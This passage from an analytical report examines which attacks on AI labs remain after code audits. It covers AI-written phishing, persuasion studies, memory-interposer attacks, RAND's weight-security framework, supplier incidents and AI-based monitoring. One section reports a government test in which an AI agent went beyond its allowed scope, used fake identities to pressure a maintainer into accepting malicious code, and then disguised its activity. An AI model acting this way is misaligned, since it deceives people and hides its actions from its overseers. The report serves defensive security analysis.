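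The 54% rate is a poor predictor of what would happen in an office. Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they were expecting messages about their interests. With about 25 people in a group, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The tie between AI and the experts is also less impressive because the experts sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

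In a much larger trial, the human expert could personalize emails too. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. To imitate an attacker who wants to stay hidden, they ran freely available models on their own hardware and gave the models only each person's email address to start from. A senior researcher also wrote 100 emails by hand, with seven minutes for each.

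| Email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | About 4% |
| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% (one email for everyone) | 24% (one email per person) |

Click rates in the second trial were probably lower partly because the university had warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. When the researchers tested the university's spam filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged only one.

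Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalization when they conclude that it nearly triples the click rate. Everyone who got a personalized email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. Some smaller groups with public information also got generic emails, and about 6% of them clicked, so the fairer comparison is 10% for personalized emails with 6% for generic ones. More information didn't help the AI, as only about 6% of the people with the most information online clicked on the personalized email. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that make a message feel personal.

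The AI emails cost less than $0.03 each, or about $0.30 per click. If an expert's time costs $60 an hour, an email that takes seven minutes costs $7, and each click costs about $29. By cutting the cost this much, AI has turned spear phishing into what Herley calls a scalable attack, which matters greatly to a criminal with 100,000 targets. An attacker targeting a single lab gains little, because so few emails are needed that either kind is cheap. If employees' clicks are independent, seven AI emails or three expert ones give a better-than-even chance of at least one click.

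People may also find AI-written phishing emails harder to recognize. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated real phishing emails as more suspicious than harmless ones, but rated AI-written spear phishing as slightly less suspicious than harmless emails. Rating emails in a survey differs from handling them in a busy inbox, and the study did not measure clicks.

### Persuasion in conversation

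An attacker who gets a reply may have to keep a conversation going. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI model or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win up to £1,000.

The debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

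AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI might therefore have a smaller advantage in a phone call to a help desk, where talking speed limits how much a caller can say, but the experiments didn't include speech.

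False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. For a help desk, that difficulty is a bigger concern than the size of the effect. The effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This decline is reassuring about elections but not about fraud, because a fraudster needs the victim to believe a story for only a few minutes.

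A person loses very little by changing an opinion or giving away part of a £1 bonus, but an employee who resets a stranger's password breaks a rule and may lose their job. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often AI could persuade an employee to do that.

### An AI agent with fake identities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw an agent try to deceive real people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

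In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

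Of these experiments, this one comes closest to displacement. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could not solve the exercise by the intended route. AISI thinks that tasks that seem nearly impossible push models toward breaking the rules, which here meant targeting a supplier's staff. However, agents sometimes did this with correct instructions too, so the seemingly blocked route doesn't fully explain the behavior.

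AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the public versions of these models may behave differently. AISI was also uncertain how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). A single failed campaign is too little evidence to tell how often such attempts would succeed. It does show how little an agent may lose by failing, since an agent can invent another contributor in minutes, while a human spy whose cover story collapses may lose months of work.

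### Which defenses for people work

The best evidence on training, the usual response to phishing, is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomized trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The employees got a simulated phishing email about once a month. Those who clicked saw a training page or, in the control group, an error message.

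Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others about 30%. Few people took in the training, and more than half of sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful.

A company can easily misjudge its own training program. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that employees often get training because they did something risky. A simple comparison of trained and untrained staff can then make useful training look ineffective. Comparing click rates over time can also mislead if the later emails are easier to spot.

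Security keys don't depend on an employee's judgment, and they stopped every targeted attack in Google's study of login challenges. Google required its more than 85,000 employees to use them in 2017 and had seen no confirmed account takeovers since, according to Engadget's *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero* (2018). That was a company statement, not a controlled trial. In CyberScoop's account of an earlier rollout, Google's researchers acknowledge that the benefit "can only be measured in terms of what did not happen".

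Suppose an AI phishing campaign reaches 1,000 employees, and 100 of them click and try to log in on a fake page. Even if training cut that number by a fifth, 80 people would still give away their passwords, and the attacker may need only one. If every account requires a security key, none of the 100 gives the attacker a usable login. But keys don't stop session theft or ClickFix, and they help little if the help desk will replace one for anyone who convincingly claims to have lost it. Czybik and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting what any one account can reach.

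### Reading protected memory

Access is a bigger obstacle to hardware attacks than money. Researchers have tested this on confidential computing, which lets a customer run a program on someone else's server without trusting its operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory so the operator can't read it. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement that the program is running on genuine, protected hardware.

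In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. SecurityWeek notes that the first two worked only on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, the type in newer servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness in current server processors. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker who can see the encrypted traffic can recognize repeated values and use them to recover secrets.

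In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their attack equipment for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They say the earlier figure was far too high, so the difference partly reflects a better estimate, not just a fall in price. The savings came from secondhand parts and outdated measuring instruments, not from AI. Besides the equipment, an attacker needs control of the server's operating system and the knowledge to interpret the traffic.

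Attackers can sometimes carry out a physical attack without entering the victim's building. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine and could then sign false attestations for any other machine. They also passed the check for Nvidia's confidential computing on AI chips while running programs with no protection. An attacker could therefore tamper with a server at home and join a network that sends secrets to any machine with a valid attestation. But to read the memory of a lab's own servers, an attacker has to enter the data center or recruit someone who works there.

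AMD says it plans no mitigation for this attack because its product isn't meant to stop physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel takes the same position (*TEE.fail*, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update. Customers can protect themselves by accepting only processors they know are in a secure place, which some networks have begun to do. When the attack became public in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

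*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more recent attack that needs no planted device. It uses software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack combines a weakness in how the processor handles its firmware (the software built into a chip) with faulty access controls on the part of the chip that stores the secret. Because firmware is code, AI could help attackers as well as defenders find flaws like these, so this kind of hardware attack could become easier, unlike planting a device.

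### What each route costs an attacker

In the table below, the prices of AI emails and memory equipment come from the experiments, and the exploit price comes from the underground listings that Kaspersky studied. The other entries are judgments based on the cases in this and earlier sections. The table omits configuration and bribery because none of these experiments tested them.

| Route | Money | Skill | Presence | Risk of exposure | Can the attacker repeat it? |
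|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: a new exploit | About $100,000 on average in underground listings, far more at the top | High, but falling with AI | None | Low until use, which may reveal the flaw | Yes, until victims patch |
| People: AI-written email | About $0.03 per email | Low | None | Low for an attacker abroad | Thousands of times |
| People: live deception | Mainly the caller's time, less for AI text chat | Moderate | None | Moderate, since an employee may report it | Yes, but failures alert the target |
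| Suppliers: a fake contributor | Low for an AI agent | Moderate to high | None | High for the attempt, which is public, but low for the person behind it | Yes, with new identities |
| Hardware: a device in a memory slot | Less than $1,000 for equipment | High | Required | High in someone else's data center | Only with access to each machine, though a stolen attestation key may work remotely |

The experiments provide the least evidence about the risk of exposure. Universities approved the phishing trials, and the hardware researchers attached devices to their own servers, so neither group risked prison. Suppose a technician would need $500,000 to accept a prison sentence and has a 10% chance of getting one for planting the device. That risk adds $50,000 to the cost of the attack, at least 50 times the price of the equipment. A state service can send phishing emails from a country that won't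 extradite the sender, but it can't protect someone inside a foreign data center in the same way.

The trials also leave out long campaigns, which probably makes deception look harder than it is for a capable attacker. Czybik and colleagues gave their human expert seven minutes per target, while an intelligence service can spend months. In the San Diego trial, a typical simulated email fooled about 10% of employees, but more than half clicked on at least one over the eight months. A real attacker can also keep trying, at the risk that someone reports the emails.

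However, clicking a phishing link does not always lead to a breach. Phishing's share of breaches in Verizon's data had not risen by October 2025, perhaps because few attackers had adopted AI personalization, or because defenses such as multi-factor authentication stopped many attacks after the click.

Personalized phishing is clearly getting cheaper, and long text conversations probably are too. Fake contributors may also become cheaper, but the only evidence is one failed attempt. Equipment for reading protected memory is cheap as well, but an attacker still needs someone beside the machine, and AI hasn't changed that. If an audit drives a capable attacker away from a lab's code, the attacker is therefore more likely to turn to people and suppliers than to tamper with hardware. For an attacker with a single target, though, cheaper phishing saves little. The harder step is getting from one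 employee's account to the model weights, and none of these trials measured its cost.

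## Which attacks on an AI lab remain after its code is audited

A leading AI lab's most valuable secret is the weights of its best model, which are stored in files that an intruder could copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to those files. The list draws on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies.

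RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out successfully. It also included a few that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. Attackers have therefore used most of the listed attacks against real organizations, though not necessarily against AI labs.

### What an audit reaches

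This report, not RAND, sorted the attacks below by whether a code audit reaches them. An attack is reached if it depends on an undiscovered flaw in code, partly reached if an audit could remove some of the flaws, settings or exposed secrets it depends on, and not reached if it would work just as well against flawless code.

| RAND's group | Reached | Partly reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
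| Running unauthorized code (4) | 2: single zero-days, zero-days at scale | 2: flaws with a patch, flaws without a full patch | 0 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | 0 | 2: exposed credentials, gaining wider access after a break-in | 2: social engineering, password guessing |
| Undermining access control (4) | 1: flaws in its code | 2: weak encryption or authentication, deliberate backdoors | 1: stolen secret material |
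| Bypassing the main security system (3) | 0 | 2: wrong settings, weaker alternative logins | 1: less secure copies of data |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | 1: flaws in machine-learning software | 2: tampered machine-learning components, prompts that trigger code | 2: model extraction, model distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | 0 | 2: reaching isolated networks, side channels | 1: eavesdropping |
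| Physical access (7) | 0 | 0 | 7: from planted devices to a military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | 0 | 1: outside code in the lab's own software | 2: outside services and equipment, vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence (5) | 0 | 0 | 5: bribes, extortion, planted job candidates, leverage over the organization, access that the organization approved |
| All (38) | 4 | 13 | 21 |

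A side channel is an unintended leak of information, such as when a computation's running time depends on a secret. An attacker can also copy a model by querying it, either working out its weights from the answers (extraction) or training another model to imitate those answers (distillation).

The four attacks in the "reached" column are there on the assumption that software vendors audit their products too. If the lab alone runs audits, only flaws in machine-learning software stay in that column, because much of that software is open source. The other three become partly reached. The 21 attacks in the last column stay there either way.

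The cases in the middle column are very mixed. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had patched the flaw more than two years earlier, and an audit of LastPass's own code would not have covered that computer. Exposed credentials are also mixed. RAND cites a count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub contained an unprotected secret, such as a password. A model reading the code could find those secrets, but not the passwords that 57% of employees write on sticky notes, according to another figure RAND cites.

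These counts are not weighted by how likely each attack is, so a military takeover counts as much as social engineering.

### Which attackers can use what remains

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time and money. Based on its experts' estimates, it scores each attack's chance of success for each tier from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible. The last three columns of this table combine these scores with the sorting above.

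| Tier | Typical operation | Feasible attacks, of 38 | Feasible and not reached | Not reached, with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | 29 | 14 | 5 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | 37 | 20 | 8 |
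| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | 38 | 21 | 16 |

An amateur has only four feasible attacks that a code audit doesn't address: social engineering, password guessing, finding a badly protected copy of the data, and planting a portable device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of a computer. A professional working alone can also attack through the lab's outside services and equipment. A lab could deal with so few attacks by requiring security keys, keeping the weights in one place and checking what people plug in.

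The number then rises from 5 to 14 at OC3, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and the scores for bribery and extortion both rise from 1 to 4. At OC4, which covers ordinary state operations, every attack outside the audit's reach is feasible except a military takeover. Nine attacks are feasible only for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the total as eight, but its table shows nine), and seven of them are outside the audit's reach.

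These scores probably overstate the danger to a well-defended lab, because they are based on attacks against an average technology company with basic security. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. The experts disagreed most about physical, supply chain and human attacks, which a code audit mostly misses, so the scores are least reliable for those attacks.

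The scores also date from 2024. RAND marked social engineering as an attack that could change very rapidly, and later trials with AI-written phishing have confirmed this, at least for cost.

### Security levels and the weakest link

RAND pairs its five tiers of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A lab at SL3, for example, can probably stop OC3 attackers. RAND generally assigned each protective measure to the level that matches the lowest tier of attackers who could feasibly carry out the attack it stops. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

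RAND writes that more investment against unauthorized code "does not compensate for gaps" in physical security or in defenses against human intelligence (spying through people). If a lab rated each defense by the strongest tier of attacker that defense could stop, the lab's overall security level would be the lowest of those ratings.

Suppose a lab rates 2 for people, 2 for code and 3 for everything else. If an AI audit raises code to 4, the lab's overall level is still 2, because the lowest rating sets the level. This is the right rule for a security promise, because a lab that claims it can stop criminal syndicates is wrong if a syndicate can bribe its way in, however good the code is.

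A lab's security level is a poor way to estimate how many attacks will succeed, because the level doesn't rise until the lab closes the last gap. Suppose 100 OC2 attackers try a lab each year. Sixty only look for software flaws, and the other 40 call employees. An audit with prompt patching could stop all 60. The lab would still fall short of SL2 because of the callers, but it would face 40 serious attackers instead of 100.

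RAND scores each attack according to whichever member of a tier is best at it. The OC3 tier includes both a disgruntled employee, who may have no zero-days, and a foreign gang, which may know nobody at the lab. Probably no single OC3 attacker could carry out all 14 attacks rated feasible for the tier. An audit can therefore stop some OC3 attackers completely without affecting others.

Social engineering has the highest score, or ties for it, at every tier, so removing every attack in the "reached" and "partly reached" columns would not change any tier's highest score. The scores can mislead here, because removing those attacks could still hinder an attacker. Deceiving an employee is usually one step of several, as in the three-step theft described earlier, and a later step may still need a flaw.

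An audit can help even against a state. RAND says defending against an attacker with two zero-days is very different from defending against one with 50, because the second can also break the monitoring software and the extra layers of protection. This is partly why it asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If a state had an 80% chance of holding a working exploit for any one layer, it would get through four independent layers 41% of the time. If audits cut that chance to 30%, it would get through less than 1% of the time, though real layers are less independent than this calculation assumes.

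States also pay less for an attack than its price suggests. RAND notes that a state with existing tools and infrastructure can reuse an exploit at little extra cost. If an audit removes the flaw, the state has to pay for a replacement or find another way in, while an engineer it has bribed remains just as useful.

### One exit for many routes

Most digital thefts of weights end with somebody copying them out of the lab. RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes. At SL4, it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days of continuous traffic, which would give the lab time to notice.

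Such a limit works the same way whether the thief came in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a bribe. In an attack tree, it hardens a step that many paths share, so it may reduce displacement more than closing any one entry point would. It doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, and it does little against distillation, which uses the model's normal answers.

RAND's experts disagreed fiercely about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and expected little lost work, while others thought them ineffective and certain to obstruct legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impossible.

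They agreed much more about confidential computing, which RAND called a strategic next step. The memory attacks described earlier have since defeated some versions of it, so its value now depends more on the guards and inspections that RAND also requires at SL4.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A lab also has to protect what its researchers know, because a thief who learns its training methods could build a strong model without stealing one. *Securing AI Model Weights* does not cover such secrets, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) extends its framework to them. The newer report supplements the earlier list of attacks on weights.

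It names 44 ways to steal such insights. Six have no counterpart in the list for weights, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and getting it from a former employee. None of the six depends on a flaw in the lab's code. The three groups covering people, physical access, and nontrivial access to data or networks make up 25 of the 44 (57%), compared with 15 of the 38 attacks on weights (39%).

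The experts in this study were most concerned about human intelligence (spying through people). They also rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, such as those that use exposed credentials, wrong settings or former employees. These attacks take little skill because they rely on mistakes by people and organizations.

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect ideas, because an engineer can explain an important one in a minute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization instead, in which each person knows only what their job requires and few people know the whole of any secret. At the highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings and travel restrictions, which would slow research.

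If a lab protects its weights thoroughly but not its ideas, an attacker may steal the ideas instead. Protecting the weights still helps the lab, because the attacker then needs a lot of computing power and time to turn the ideas into a model.

### Three incidents that began outside the lab's code

Intruders already attack AI labs through suppliers and people. At least three incidents in 2025 and 2026 began this way, but they can't show how common such attacks are compared with attacks through code.

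In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that tracked how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel reported a phishing attack by text message, according to *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack* (Paganini, 2025). The attacker obtained limited data about developers who used OpenAI's models. A later clarification in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (OpenAI, 2025) added that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected. No chats, passwords or payment details leaked, according to OpenAI's statement, as reproduced by OODA Loop. Auditing OpenAI's code could not have prevented this, because the intruder was never in OpenAI's systems. Giving Mixpanel less data would have reduced the loss.

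Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's source said they used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such use is different from copying the model's weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. A code audit would probably not have stopped someone with a contractor's valid login, but tighter contractor permissions or an alarm for unusual use might have.

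The third case involved TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* says the attack affected the keys the company uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. A signature tells a computer that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the keys could disguise malicious software as OpenAI's. The company found no sign that anyone had done so, and it said the attack did not affect customers' passwords. It began issuing its apps with new certificates and told Mac users to update by June 12, 2026. An audit of OpenAI's own code would not have helped, but a model that checked each outside package before installation might have, if OpenAI had waited for the result.

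The Mixpanel attack came before Mozilla's large AI audits of early 2026, so those audits can't have caused it. The public accounts of the other two attacks give no sign that the intruders had tried the lab's code and given up.

### What labs aim to stop

RAND noted in 2024 that several labs had published safety policies that often defined the security a model needs by the attackers it should withstand, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

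A lab that aims to stop criminal syndicates and insiders has to deal with all 29 attacks that are feasible at OC3, including the 14 that an audit doesn't reach. If it excludes state attackers from its aim, it can set aside the nine attacks that only states can carry out. It still has to deal with bribery, extortion and tampered equipment, because criminals can use those too.

Outsiders know little about which security level each lab has reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker stressed that no lab says this publicly. If the guess is right, most leading labs are just reaching SL3, where the number of attacks that a code audit can't address rises from 5 to 14.

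Some work on the higher levels has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centers that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for data centers that run trained models. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information through in one direction only. Both are plans, and neither shows that any lab has carried them out. In 2024, RAND had said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

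Labs have also put more people on security. In August 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Because that figure includes reliability and privacy, it doesn't measure how much effort went into securing suppliers, staff or buildings.

### An attacker with few other targets

In the crime studies, hardening often led offenders to choose another target or stop. Those findings are much less reassuring for AI labs, because a state that wants the best model in the world may have only two or three labs to choose from, or only one if that lab is clearly ahead. An attacker who must have one lab's weights can respond to an audit only by changing method, waiting or giving up.

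An attacker has less reason to target a particular lab when a good substitute for its model is available. A thief gains the value of the stolen weights minus the value of the best substitute, such as a model that anyone can download. Suppose the weights are worth 10 to an attacker, and the cheapest remaining attack, such as compromising a supplier or paying a bribe, costs 3. If a free model provides 8 of the 10, the theft gains the attacker only 2 and isn't worthwhile. If the free model provides only 3, the theft gains 7, so the attacker will go ahead.

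A lab therefore faces the most persistent attackers when its lead is largest. By the same reasoning, weights should lose value to a thief as free models catch up, so delaying a theft by a year could prevent much of the harm.

Other copies of a model's weights are a second, easily overlooked kind of substitute target. The same weights may exist in several places, and RAND considers five settings in which a lab must protect them: training, research, internal use, public service, and installation at another organization. An attacker who gives up on the lab's own servers can try to steal the same model from another place. Keeping fewer copies removes some of these alternatives.

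None of this applies to a gang that wants a ransom or a list of customers. The gang can get either from thousands of other companies, so a thorough audit of the lab's code may well send it elsewhere, as the protected cars in Mexico did with some thieves. If a state also goes elsewhere and steals a rival lab's model, the first lab has kept its secret, but the public may face the same danger.

### AI that checks more than code

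A lab can also use AI to check its settings, accounts and suppliers, which is the best reply to this pessimism. RAND's higher security levels already include some of this work, with automatic detection of unusual behavior around the model weights at SL3 and automated attempts to steal them at SL4. AI agents could make such tests cheaper and more frequent. A lab could give an agent an ordinary employee's account, ask it to reach the weights, and close any path it finds. Another agent could search for forgotten copies of the weights.

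In our judgment, 11 of the 21 attacks that a code audit doesn't reach would often leave traces that a model could find. They are social engineering, password guessing, insecure copies, extraction, distillation, planted portable devices, vendors with access to information, bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, and access that the organization approved. The model can't prevent the first step of most of these attacks, but it may detect an account that starts to behave strangely or a customer who asks millions of odd questions.

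Theft of a model's weights is hard to notice because it is so rare. Suppose a lab's staff perform 100,000 sensitive actions a day, and a monitoring model wrongly flags one in 1,000. That makes 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year, compared with perhaps one real theft. If only 500 actions a day touch the weights, the same monitoring model raises one false alarm every two days, and a person can investigate each one properly. Monitoring therefore works much better once a lab has cut the number of people and programs that can reach the weights.

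A bribed employee can also help an attacker while doing only their usual tasks. If those tasks include moving model weights between servers, one more transfer may look ordinary. Requiring a second person to approve each transfer would stop that employee unless the attacker bribes both people, and it doesn't depend on an AI model to judge which transfers are suspicious. RAND includes approval by more than one person among its measures for security level 3 (SL3).

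Attackers can also exploit a lab's own AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to employees who are not authorized to see it. A security agent that can read every account and setting would be an even more attractive target. A lab would have to log the agent's actions and limit what it can see, as it would for a powerful administrator.

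The other ten attacks involve less material that a model can read. They include eavesdropping, stolen secret material, equipment that arrives already tampered with, leverage over the company and most kinds of physical intrusion. A lab needs guards, inspections and careful purchasing to defend against them, and it could put some of the effort it saves on code into these measures. They matter most for a lab that expects attacks from states. The only one of the ten that is feasible at OC2 is compromising a service or piece of equipment that the lab uses, which RAND gives a 20% to 40% chance of success.
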